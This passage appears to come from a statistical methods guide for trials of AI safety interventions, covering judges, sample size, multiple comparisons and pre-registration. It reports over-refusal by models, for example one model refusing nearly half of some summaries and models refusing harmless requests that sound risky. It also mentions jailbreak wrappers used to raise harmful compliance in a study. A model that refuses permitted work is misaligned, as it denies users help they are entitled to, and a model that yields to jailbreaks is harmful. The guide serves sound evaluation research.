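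The largest fall was in Gemma-3 12B, plausibly because the instruction banned separate notes disputing a document's claim. On documents about social groups, this model had often reported the claim and added such a note. Under the instruction, the notes disappeared and the model's faithfulness on these documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Researchers would have recommended the instruction if they had tested only GPT-4o, and rejected it if they had tested only Gemma-3 12B.

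Models from the same developer can differ too. Casademunt and colleagues found that the effects of honesty fine-tuning and of a prompt asking for honesty varied greatly between the two Qwen3 models they tested. If the claim is about models in general, researchers should test models of different sizes from different developers and report the result for each, because a median doesn't show which models got worse. A developer who wants to fix one chatbot can test only that chatbot's model, but should repeat the trial after replacing the model.

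Researchers also need to know exactly which model they tested. Zahraei and colleagues accessed the commercial models through names that do not identify a fixed version, and they acknowledge that this makes those results harder to reproduce. Open models avoid the problem because researchers can keep a copy.

### Choosing the primary outcome

The primary outcome should measure the specific harm that the developer wants to prevent, which a broad category such as faithfulness may not do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Tulu-3 70B-DPO had similar rates of faithful summaries (66.7% and 65.5%) on documents they disagreed with. On the safety-related documents, however, Claude refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%, while Tulu silently reversed it in 46.9%. Readers notice a refusal but have no reason to suspect a reversal. A hospital that uses a model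 to summarise patients' notes might therefore choose silent reversals as its primary outcome and count refusals separately.

The outcome should also match how people use the model, since an auditor can ask a question several times but a chatbot user usually does not. Casademunt and colleagues reported a rise from 26% to 73%, but they pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The developer should score single answers instead. She also needs questions on which the untreated model often fails, since the intervention can't improve on a control that already scores perfectly.

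### Measuring side effects

A model that refuses every question tells no lies, so Casademunt and colleagues recorded refusals separately and noted whether the model stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. The developer likewise needs to detect a fix that makes her chatbot useless or stubborn. She should at least measure its accuracy on ordinary questions, the share of valid corrections it accepts, and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Some of the harmless requests should look risky, such as asking how to kill a computer process, because an overcautious model is most likely to refuse those.

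Side effects can be much larger than the intended effect. Zahraei and colleagues studied a model that summarizes documents less faithfully when it disagrees with them. They suspected that safety training was partly responsible, so they trained the model with and without the safety examples in its data. Leaving out the examples narrowed the faithfulness gap only slightly, from 21.8 to 20.2 points, while the model's score on a separate set of safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4 and its general ability score fell from 64.3 to 59.1. The team was looking for a cause rather than proposing a fix, but a trial that measured only faithfulness would have shown a small improvement.

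### How a composite score hides harm

It is tempting to combine the outcomes into one score, which makes the interventions easy to rank. Even a simple difference between two rates can mislead. Zahraei and colleagues' main measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{faithfulness on accepted claims} - \text{faithfulness on disputed claims}$$

When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising a document, its faithfulness fell from 99.0% to 42.4% on accepted claims and from 66.7% to 10.3% on disputed ones. The two falls were almost equal, so the gap between the rates barely changed, from 32.3 points to 32.1. The researchers noticed the falls because they reported both rates as well as the gap.

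Averages have the same weakness. Suppose the developer tests two fixes and averages three outcomes, all scored so that higher is better.

| | Keeps correct answers when a user objects | Accepts valid corrections | Answers harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Fix A | 75% | 78% | 93% | 82% |
| Fix B | 98% | 55% | 93% | 82% |

The two fixes have the same average score, even though fix B makes the chatbot reject almost half of all valid corrections. If the developer gives the first outcome half the weight and the others a quarter each, B wins by 86 to 80. Because the choice of weights can change the result, a team would have to set them in advance too.

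A better rule is to rank the fixes by the primary outcome alone and set a separate limit for each side effect in advance. If the developer will accept a loss of at most five points in valid corrections, fix A passes and fix B fails, however large its gains on other outcomes.

### Keeping a held-out test

Casademunt and colleagues used 10 questions to tune each method and ran only its best version on the other 90. This kept the test questions out of the tuning. But all 100 questions came from the same pool, so the test cannot show whether a method works on a different kind of dishonesty.

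A stronger held-out test changes the kind of task as well as the wording, as Cooney and colleagues did with their translation task. For the sycophancy trial, the developer could tune the fixes on trivia questions in which the user objects bluntly, then hold back questions about medicine and law in which the user politely cites a mistaken source. She should report the results for familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately. A defence tested only against a fixed set of attacks can look stronger than it is, because real attackers adapt.

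### Validating an LLM judge

All these measurements involve thousands of answers, so an LLM judge usually does most of the scoring. Before relying on the judge, researchers should compare its labels with those of people who have used the same instructions. Zahraei and colleagues had five people label the same random sample of 100 summaries without seeing the judge's labels. The majority agreed with the judge on whether a summary was faithful in every case, and on which of eight categories it belonged to in 99% of cases.

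Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of summaries are faithful, a judge that calls every summary faithful will agree with people 90% of the time without detecting a single failure. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the judge that always says "faithful", observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. On a version of kappa for several raters, the five people scored 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.87 for the eight categories. Researchers should measure agreement among people before they test a judge. If people cannot agree on the labels, the instructions need rewriting, and no judge can be shown to apply them correctly. The three judges in Bonás and colleagues' steering study disagreed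 widely about harmfulness, which suggests that it may be harder to label than faithfulness.

Even with perfect agreement on 100 items, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3%. If the sample were spread evenly over the 22 models in the study, it would also contain fewer than five summaries from each, too few to show that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

In a comparative trial, a judge whose error rate differs between arms is worse than one that is equally inaccurate in all of them. Suppose the chatbot gives in to users 20% of the time in both arms, but the fix makes it give in more tactfully. If the judge catches 95% of these cases in the control arm but only 70% in the treated arm, the measured rates will be 19% and 14%. The fix would appear to produce a five-point improvement, which is enough to meet the developer's threshold.

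The human sample should therefore include answers from every arm, with extra examples of the rare failures that matter most, and the researchers should report the judge's accuracy for each arm. They should also hide each answer's arm from both the human raters and the judge. Zahraei and colleagues' judge received only the document, the claim and the summary, without the label marking the claim as accepted or disputed. Hiding the arm is harder when a fix leaves visible traces, such as a standard disclaimer. The researchers can then remove the disclaimer from a sample of answers and check whether the judge's scores change.

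## How many prompts, training runs and models are needed

A trial is large enough if it can distinguish a difference that matters from differences that arise by chance. In an AI trial, chance differences come from the model's choice of words, the choice of prompts, the random seed of each training run, the judge and the choice of model. Researchers tend to add prompts because doing so is easy, but extra prompts don't correct for a training run that went unusually well by chance or a judge that scores in an unusual way.

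### Where the variation comes from

A model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Some prompts are also more likely than others to bring out the fault. If each of $N$ prompts gets $K$ answers, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\text{variance between prompts}}{N} + \frac{\text{variance between answers to the same prompt}}{N \times K}$$

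More prompts reduce both the noise from the choice of prompts and the noise from variation between answers to the same prompt, while more answers per prompt reduce only the second. If both cost the same, a new prompt is worth at least as much as another answer to an old one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that asking each question three times on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, wasted two-thirds of the budget. Repeated answers become useful when good prompts run out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers made the comparisons much more precise.

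Whether the choice of prompts counts as noise depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the current guidance on this from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Error bars are wider for the population, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the population. The developer of the sycophantic chatbot needs accuracy across the population because she cares about questions her users have yet to ask. Miller (2024) also treats test questions as a sample from a larger unseen population.

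The choice of LLM judge can add more noise than the wording of its instructions. Messing had three LLM judges label 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording for 4%. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance. Error bars that ignore these choices become more misleading as the test grows, because they shrink while the error from the judge stays the same.

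Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds. If run results follow a bell curve, that range suggests a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

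How much results vary between training runs depends on the method and the measurement, so researchers have to measure the variation in their own setting. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using two seeds for each of three recipes. The seeds differed by at most 2.3 points on harmful answers but by up to 8 points on refusals of harmless requests, so a trial sized for its primary outcome may be too small to check side effects. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs of a method for improving mathematical reasoning had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

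### Measuring the noise by changing nothing

The simplest way to measure noise is to repeat the control. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that route each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Using fewer experts can make these models faster, and the researchers tested whether it also weakens refusals. They gave each model 472 harmful requests in three forms: plain, and inside each of two jailbreaks (wrappers meant to stop the model refusing).

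They also ran seven unchanged models four more times, shuffling the order of the requests. The models always output their most probable next word, so the answers should have been identical, but small differences in how graphics processors batch their arithmetic changed some of them. Across 84 comparisons with the first run, up to 12.5% of requests changed label. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the overall rate never moved by more than 2.75 percentage points. Four comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, against 4.2 expected by chance.

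Under one jailbreak, using fewer experts raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered by 18.4 percentage points, well beyond the variation between control runs. The increase was 17.4 to 19.1 points whichever of the five control runs served as the comparison. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which the team added later, all four control reruns scored 1.5 to 3.6 points below the first run. With only the first run, the team would have compared the intervention with an unusually high baseline.

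These reruns measure the right noise for an intervention that needs no training. They don't measure how much results vary between training runs, because every rerun used the same finished model. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, retesting a finished model changed its score by at most 0.51 points, while retraining from new seeds produced standard deviations of 12% to 43% of the average score. A trial of a training method therefore has to retrain the control each time it repeats it.

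In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They retrained one configuration with different seeds only after building five more training datasets to fix what looked like a data problem. Its accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was wider than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. The share of reasoning written in Greek was the same in all three runs.

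Three runs still give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs. The estimate was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even with ten runs, the interval would extend from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. For very large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few saved versions of the model within one training run instead, which takes less compute. This measures how much results fluctuate late in that run, but not how much they would differ with another seed.

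### A worked example

Suppose a team compares four interventions with a sham-trained control. The control shows the unwanted behaviour on 30% of prompts, and the smallest useful reduction is 10 points, to 20%. The team wants 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. Because it is testing four interventions, it divides the usual 5% threshold by four and requires a p-value below 0.0125. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the intervention did nothing.)

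Ignoring differences between training runs for now, the number of independent prompts per arm is

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)]}{(p_c - p_t)^2}$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_t$ are the rates in the control and treated arms. The value $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the number of standard errors a result must lie from zero to pass the threshold, which is 2.498 for a two-sided threshold of 0.0125. The value $z_{\beta}$ is the extra margin for 90% power, 1.282. So

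$$N = \frac{(2.498 + 1.282)^2 \times (0.21 + 0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 529$$

At the ordinary 5% threshold, 1.960 replaces 2.498 and the answer is 389. Correcting for four interventions therefore costs 36% more prompts.

Now suppose that retraining any arm with a new seed changes its true rate with a standard deviation of 6 points. The team trains $R$ models per arm and divides $N$ prompts among them. In squared percentage points, the variance of the difference between two arms is

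$$\frac{2 \times 6^2}{R} + \frac{3{,}700}{N}$$

To keep 90% power, the standard error can be at most 10/3.78, or 2.65 points, so this variance can be at most 7.0. With ten runs per arm, the first term alone is 7.2, so no number of prompts would be enough.

| Training runs per arm | Variance due to runs | Prompts needed per arm | Training runs in all five arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | No number is enough | 50 |
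| 11 | 6.5 | About 8,100 | 55 |
| 15 | 4.8 | About 1,680 | 75 |
| 20 | 3.6 | About 1,090 | 100 |
| 40 | 1.8 | About 710 | 200 |

Education researchers have the same problem when they test two teaching methods in one classroom each. Adding pupils gives a more precise measurement of those classrooms, but one may have had a better teacher. Adding prompts likewise gives a more precise measurement of the particular models the team happened to train.

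The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 4 points instead of 6, ten runs per arm are enough, with about 970 prompts. If the smallest useful reduction is 5 points, the threshold the chatbot developer chose, the team needs about 2,270 prompts per arm even without run-to-run variation. With a standard deviation of 6 points, it also needs at least 42 runs.

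Few safety teams can afford this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, but they didn't have the budget for either. Under the assumptions above, a team limited to three runs per arm would have 90% power only if the true reduction were at least 18 points. Large effects do occur, and less variable methods need fewer runs. *SafeEvo* (2026) confined safety training to selected components of a model and compared this with training an equal number chosen at random. On Llama, all four runs with the selected components answered a smaller share of harmful requests (at most 8.8%) than any of the 18 random controls (at least 11.3%).

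### Simplifications, and what pairing gains

The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but often they are not. For example, Bonás and colleagues took 20 responses from each of 40 scenarios. If responses within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$ times as large, and the 800 responses would provide about as much information as 167 independent ones.

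The calculation also assumes a perfect judge. A judge that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would shrink the 10-point difference to 8.5 points and raise the number of prompts needed from 529 to about 760. The calculation also treats the run-to-run variation as known and equal in every arm. The team will have to estimate that variation from the same runs, so it should add a few runs as a margin.

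Pairing works in the team's favour. The 529 assumes that each arm answers different prompts, but copies of a model can all answer the same ones. Hard prompts then affect both arms, and much of their effect cancels when the team subtracts one result from the other. Suppose an intervention removes the unwanted behaviour on 15% of prompts and introduces it on 5%, for the same net reduction of 10 points. The variance per prompt falls from 0.37 to

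$$0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$$

and the team needs about 272 prompts instead of 529. Wang's comparisons point to a similar saving, since the paired variance on most tests was close to the variance of one model's score alone. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to show a significant difference without pairing and by 8 with it. With pairing and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points were enough.

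Pairing cannot make up for too few training runs, because random variation from training is independent between separately trained models. With twenty runs per arm, pairing lowers the number of prompts needed from about 1,090 to about 560, but ten runs per arm are still too few.

The analysis has to account for answers that share a prompt or a training run. If a team treats every answer as independent, its error bars will be too narrow. A mixed model, which Keller and colleagues recommend considering, can estimate separate variances for prompts and for repeated answers, and a team can add another for training runs. A team can also recompute the result many times on random resamples of both prompts and runs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) did this and got wider intervals than from resampling prompts alone, although it had only three seeds, which is few for this method. NIST's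 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on a companion draft about running such tests.

### How many models

A trial of several models also has to allow for the differences between them. In SafeStart, using fewer experts under the same jailbreak changed harmful answers by −5.3 to +18.4 points across the seven models in the main analysis. The average change was 3.6 points, with a standard deviation between models of 8.4, so the 95% interval for the average effect across models of this kind is about −4 to +11. Hundreds more prompts per model would barely narrow this interval. Potraghloo and colleagues concluded that no common effect described the models and that each needed its own test.

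A team that wants to draw conclusions about models in general does better to test more models with fewer runs on each, even though the estimate for each model will be imprecise.

### Testing several interventions at once

If a useless intervention has a 5% chance of passing a test, testing ten of them independently gives a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, chance of at least one false success. Sharing one control of the same size lowers this to about 29%. The expected number of false successes is still 0.5, but they tend to occur together because a control arm that does badly by chance makes every intervention look good.

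Three corrections hold the chance of any false success in the whole trial to 5%. Bonferroni's divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method puts the p-values in order, compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Dunnett's test is designed for several treatments with one control and takes the overlap between the comparisons into account. For four equal arms and large samples, its threshold is about 0.0147. The three can disagree about the same invented results:

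| Intervention | p-value | Bonferroni | Dunnett | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | Success | Success | Success |
| B | 0.014 | No | Success | Success |
| C | 0.020 | No | No | Success |
| D | 0.200 | No | No | No |

Holm's method is the better default for the analysis because it never yields fewer successes than Bonferroni's and needs no extra assumptions. Potraghloo and colleagues used it for their 21 main tests. Bonferroni's method is still convenient for planning because it gives one threshold for the sample-size formula. Dunnett's test would reduce the 529 prompts only to about 510, and it requires knowing how strongly the comparisons overlap. A step-by-step version of Dunnett's test is at least as powerful as Holm's method when its assumptions hold.

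Statisticians disagree about whether to correct for multiple comparisons when interventions merely share a control. Those against correction point out that four separate two-arm trials would each use the 5% threshold, and nobody would expect a correction across them. They argue that a team shouldn't face a stricter test because it saved money by sharing a control. The comparisons address separate questions if the interventions come from different developers and lead to different decisions.

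Those in favour reply that readers and developers act on the trial as a whole. Readers and developers will learn that one of the interventions worked, and the chance that this is false grows with every arm. The shared control strengthens this argument, because one unlucky control can produce several false successes that seem to confirm one another.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons should depend on the decision at stake. The chatbot developer will deploy whichever fix wins, so her four comparisons amount to one question and she should correct. So should a team testing four versions of one method. A trial of unrelated interventions can reasonably report each at the 5% level, as long as it also publishes the corrected results. Safety researchers have good reason to lean towards correction, since a false positive may lead developers to deploy a useless safeguard, and extra prompts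 are usually easy to add. Extra training runs are harder to add, and in the worked example correction raises the minimum from 8 per arm to 11.

Correction for multiple comparisons applies when any one success would be enough for a claim. If a fix must instead meet the primary outcome's target and stay within every side-effect limit before the team calls it a success, adding limits makes a false success less likely.

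### How large to make the shared control

Every comparison uses the control, so precision there is worth more than precision in any single intervention. With $k$ interventions, $n$ runs for each and $n_c$ for the control, the variance of each comparison is proportional to $1/n + 1/n_c$. For a fixed total of $kn + n_c$ runs, this is smallest when

$$n_c = \sqrt{k} \times n$$

With four interventions, the control arm should have twice as many runs as each intervention arm. The worked trial had twenty runs in each of its five arms, or 100 in total. Using fifteen runs for each intervention and thirty for the control would give each comparison with the control the same run-to-run variance, because $1/15 + 1/30 = 1/20 + 1/20$, but would take 90 runs, a saving of 10%. With ten interventions, the saving rises to about 21%.

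The rule assumes that runs cost the same and vary by the same amount in every arm. Training a sham control costs about as much as training an intervention, so the rule suits it well. An untouched model needs no training and has no run-to-run variation, so the team only has to collect enough answers from it. When all arms answer the same prompts, the rule applies to the number of training runs but not to the number of prompts.

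### Dropping arms early

A team can save runs by checking the results partway through and dropping interventions that are clearly failing. Suppose the worked trial pauses after ten of its twenty runs per arm, with half the prompts used. The standard error of each comparison is then about 3.7 points. A rule to drop any intervention that has reduced the behaviour by less than 3 points would remove about 79% of useless interventions and about 3% of those with a true effect of 10 points. If all four interventions were useless, the team would save about 31 of its 100 runs on average.

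Dropping failures in this way does not increase the chance of a false success, provided the final threshold stays the same, but stopping early to declare a success does. A team that tests a useless intervention at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it passes, has about a 14% chance of a false success. Medical trials therefore use a much stricter threshold for early tests, often a p-value below 0.001, and keep the final threshold close to 5%.

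The team has to decide when and by what rule it will drop arms before it sees any results. If the trial depends on a commercial model or judge that its provider might update, the team should also keep running the control alongside the remaining arms. The team can drop an intervention at any time if it badly damages the model, but still has to report it.

### The luck of the winner

Even after a correction for multiple comparisons, the winning intervention will usually look better than it is, because choosing the highest score favors methods whose scores were raised by chance. If all the methods are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the top scorer of four will look about 1.0 standard errors better than it really is, the top scorer of ten about 1.5, and the top scorer of 150, as in Chen and colleagues' search, about 2.6.

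If a team trains each of 150 methods once and tests it on 500 prompts, with the rates and run-to-run variation of the worked example, each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Even if none of the methods worked, the best would appear to cut the unwanted behaviour from 30% to below 14%. Testing each on far more prompts would hardly help, because almost all of that error comes from variation between training runs.

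The bias is smaller when the methods' errors are correlated. It is also smaller when the methods really differ in performance, since the best one then needs less luck to win. But it arises whenever someone reports the best of many attempts. Messing cites an analysis showing that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the highest score.

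The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of results and estimate its effect on another. The team retrains the winner and the control from new seeds, tests them on unused prompts, and reports the new difference as the estimate. Retesting the same trained model would not remove the effect of luck in its training. After a large search, the team should retrain and retest several of the top methods, because the leading one may have come first through a single lucky run.

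## Writing the pre-registration

Even a large trial can mislead if the team decides how to score the answers after reading them. Within minutes, the chatbot developer could reword the user's objection, exclude a few awkward questions or switch to another judge, and any of these changes might make a failed fix look successful. Pre-registration guards against this only if the document covers every choice that could affect the result.

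### Why cheap experiments need it more

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents need pre-registration more than most because they cost little and leave the researcher many choices. Psychologists also have many choices, but they must recruit and pay people for every new version of an experiment. Machine learning researchers can rerun a standard benchmark for very little money, but they all use the same questions and scoring rules. Someone testing an AI agent has neither constraint, so she can try a dozen prompts in an afternoon and publish the one that worked without telling readers about the others.

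Vaccaro ran a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned earlier. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of the experiment. She scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick among them to report that models share the human bias, lack it or have the opposite one.

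Part of this range must reflect real differences between models and questions, because each version used one model and one question. A researcher who averaged over all five questions would have had fewer versions to choose from. The simulation shows that defensible choices can reverse a conclusion, but not how often they do so in published work.

### What to put in each field

The table shows how the developer might pre-register her trial comparing fine-tuning on synthetic examples with the instruction she already uses. The entries are invented and shortened.

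| Field | Her entry | Undisclosed choice that it closes off |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Fine-tuned models abandon fewer correct answers than the original model with the instruction | Presenting a surprise as a prediction |
| Model version | SmolLM3-3B, with a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file | Switching to a model on which the fix works |
| Prompts | All 1,000 questions, the objections and the system prompt, word for word | Rewording the objection until the fix looks good |
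| Sampling settings | Temperature (randomness) 0.7, one answer per question, limit of 500 tokens | Rerunning at other settings, or giving one arm more room to answer |
| Training recipe | Dataset, learning rate, number of steps and ten listed seeds | Reporting only the best seeds |
| Judge | Exact judge model and its full instructions | Changing the judge after seeing the scores |
| Exclusions | Drop questions that the original model gets wrong before any objection; count unreadable replies as failures | Discarding answers that hurt the fix |
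| Primary outcome | Share of correct answers abandoned after one objection | Choosing whichever measure improved most |
| Analysis | Difference between arms, with a 95% interval from resampling questions and training runs; adopt the fix if the reduction is at least five points and the interval excludes zero | Trying several tests and reporting the most favourable |
| Stopping rule | Ten training runs, with no analysis before the last one finishes | Stopping at a lucky moment, or adding runs after a disappointing result |
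| Pilot work | Six wordings and two recipes tried on 50 other questions, with results attached | Passing off a tuned design as a first attempt |

Vaccaro's template covers similar ground for experiments on finished models. A trial of training methods needs the recipe as well.

Vaccaro recommends recording a model's exact version and, for models accessed over the internet, the date of access. A product name alone is not enough to identify a model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of six models, David Gringras accessed one under the name "mistral-large-latest", which its developer can reassign to a newer model. He also had to discard 2,000 answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

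Settings that look like technical details can change the score. In a February 2026 post about his study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras recounts how government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to their limits on answer length and their rules for extracting the final answer. In Gringras's own study, Llama 4's accuracy on the bias test BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when he counted its last stated answer instead of its first. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers.

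The rule for unreadable answers can change the direction of an effect. In one of Gringras's comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro did 1.6 points worse than its control when he counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 0.6 points better when he left them out. The registration should state whether the team will retry, exclude or count unreadable answers and refusals.

Training recipes are harder to fix in advance because researchers usually have to try several before one works. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a two-part protocol that deals with this. Researchers record the problem, data, measures and baselines before training. They record the method and training details after training and tuning, but before they open the test data. The developer could likewise register her questions and primary outcome first, tune the recipe on separate questions, and then register the final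 recipe before training the ten models for the trial.

Vaccaro asks researchers who run pilots to state how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but a researcher may have chosen the fifteenth because it happened to produce the expected result. Gringras ran a pilot on about 130 questions per arm, used it only to check that the software worked, and discarded the answers. A team that expects to adjust its design after a pilot can register the rule for doing so. The developer might state that she will use more forceful objections if the original model gives in on fewer than 10% of the pilot questions.

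These fields help only if the entries are specific. The research-methods blog Data Colada discusses a study that found many psychology registrations too uninformative, especially those based on a template from the registry AsPredicted. An entry such as "an LLM judge will score sycophancy" leaves the developer free to change the judge, its instructions and the definition of sycophancy. She can check her document by asking a colleague to run the trial from it alone.

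### The *Safety Under Scaffolding* study

Gringras, a doctor studying public health at Harvard, borrowed several methods from clinical trials. He wanted to know whether a model's safety scores still hold when developers place it in a *scaffold*, software that takes the model through several steps. He did not test safety interventions, but his study has the structure of a comparative trial.

The control sent each question straight to the model. The ReAct scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it. The map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts, had the model answer each part separately, and then had it combine the answers.

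Six models answered up to 2,617 questions in each of these four configurations. The questions tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether models refuse the right requests. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers in the October 2026 version of the paper. A program checked about four-fifths of them against a multiple-choice key. An LLM judge scored the rest after the software removed signs of which model and scaffold produced each answer.

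Across all models and tests, 75.9% of answers were safe in the control arm and 68.6% with map-reduce, a loss of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds each lost 0.8 points. Gringras had registered an equivalence margin of 2 points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, and both small losses passed an equivalence test at that margin. Neither would have passed with a margin of 1 point, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could have reported either that these scaffolds were equivalent to the control or that the test had failed to show equivalence.

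Some effects on individual tests and models were much larger than the averages. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias test by 7.6 points and raised them on the truthfulness test by 4.1. Map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8. When Gringras compared the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds with the control on each test separately, only four of the eight comparisons met the 2-point margin.

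Gringras had also registered four predictions about particular tests, and only one came true. For example, he predicted that no scaffold would affect truthfulness, but map-reduce cut it from 83.5% to 64.2%. Because the prediction was on public record, he could not later claim to have expected the fall.

He then looked for the cause. Most of the tests were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a follow-up on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models, but none in Llama 4. He also added an instruction to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

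Gringras therefore ran a second experiment, in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 on truthfulness and 4.8 on bias, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These gaps include differences in scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge marked the open-ended ones. A team that pre-registers a benchmark without specifying its format can therefore still change its score by 5 to 20 points when it chooses the format.

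Changing the scoring rule could also reverse a finding. Gringras had registered an LLM judge for the refusal test, but an earlier version of his paper identified refusals by searching for key phrases. When he returned to the judge, four of five exploratory findings reversed or turned out to be mostly or partly artifacts of the key-phrase method. One measure for DeepSeek changed from a 14.2-point fall to a 3.6-point rise. The share of intermediate steps that seemed to leak harmful information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. Because the registration named the judge, anyone who compared it with the earlier version of the paper could have spotted the switch to key phrases.

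Pre-registration does not catch faulty code. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, a scoring program counted the pronoun "I" as an answer option, which inflated the gap between two products to 48 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, and the corrected gap was 15 points. He had also built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study. When he excluded that model, the loss with map-reduce fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points and the two small losses were no longer statistically significant. Only a replication with independently built software could show whether his software favoured Opus 4.6 in less obvious ways.

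### When the registered test measures the wrong thing

The sycophancy questions that Gringras first registered turned out not to test sycophancy. He had taken 500 items from the persona section of a collection published by Anthropic. They asked for facts about AI systems, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Wrong answers to these questions reflect ignorance or confusion rather than sycophancy.

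He replaced these items after they had been used in early data collection. In an addendum to the registration, he added 500 questions from the collection's sycophancy section, in which a user with strong opinions asks the model for its own view. He kept the old items under the label "AI factual recall" and reported their 12,000 answers separately, as a control with no safety content. Readers can therefore see both the mistake and the correction, which deleting the old items would have hidden.

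An addendum is weaker evidence than an original registration because the researcher may have seen some results before writing it. This matters here because the one prediction that came true was about sycophancy, where the multi-agent scaffold raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points. An addendum should therefore include its date and state which data the team had already collected and looked at.

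### Figures that changed between versions

Several of the study's figures changed between February and October 2026.

| | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the main analysis | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Loss with map-reduce | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Gap between formats on the bias test | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Reliability of a combined safety score (95% interval) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |
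| Status of the format experiment | Pre-registered and confirmatory | Exploratory, with the design fixed before data collection |

The total is smaller because of 2,696 exclusions, most of them answers from the wrong Gemini model. The main result held, but other claims became weaker. The reliability figure estimates how consistently one combined score would rank the models if the tests and scaffolds changed, where 1 is perfect consistency. In the February post, Gringras concluded that no combined score could be reliable, but the interval was already too wide to support that. The October paper claims only that the evidence does not justify relying on such a score.

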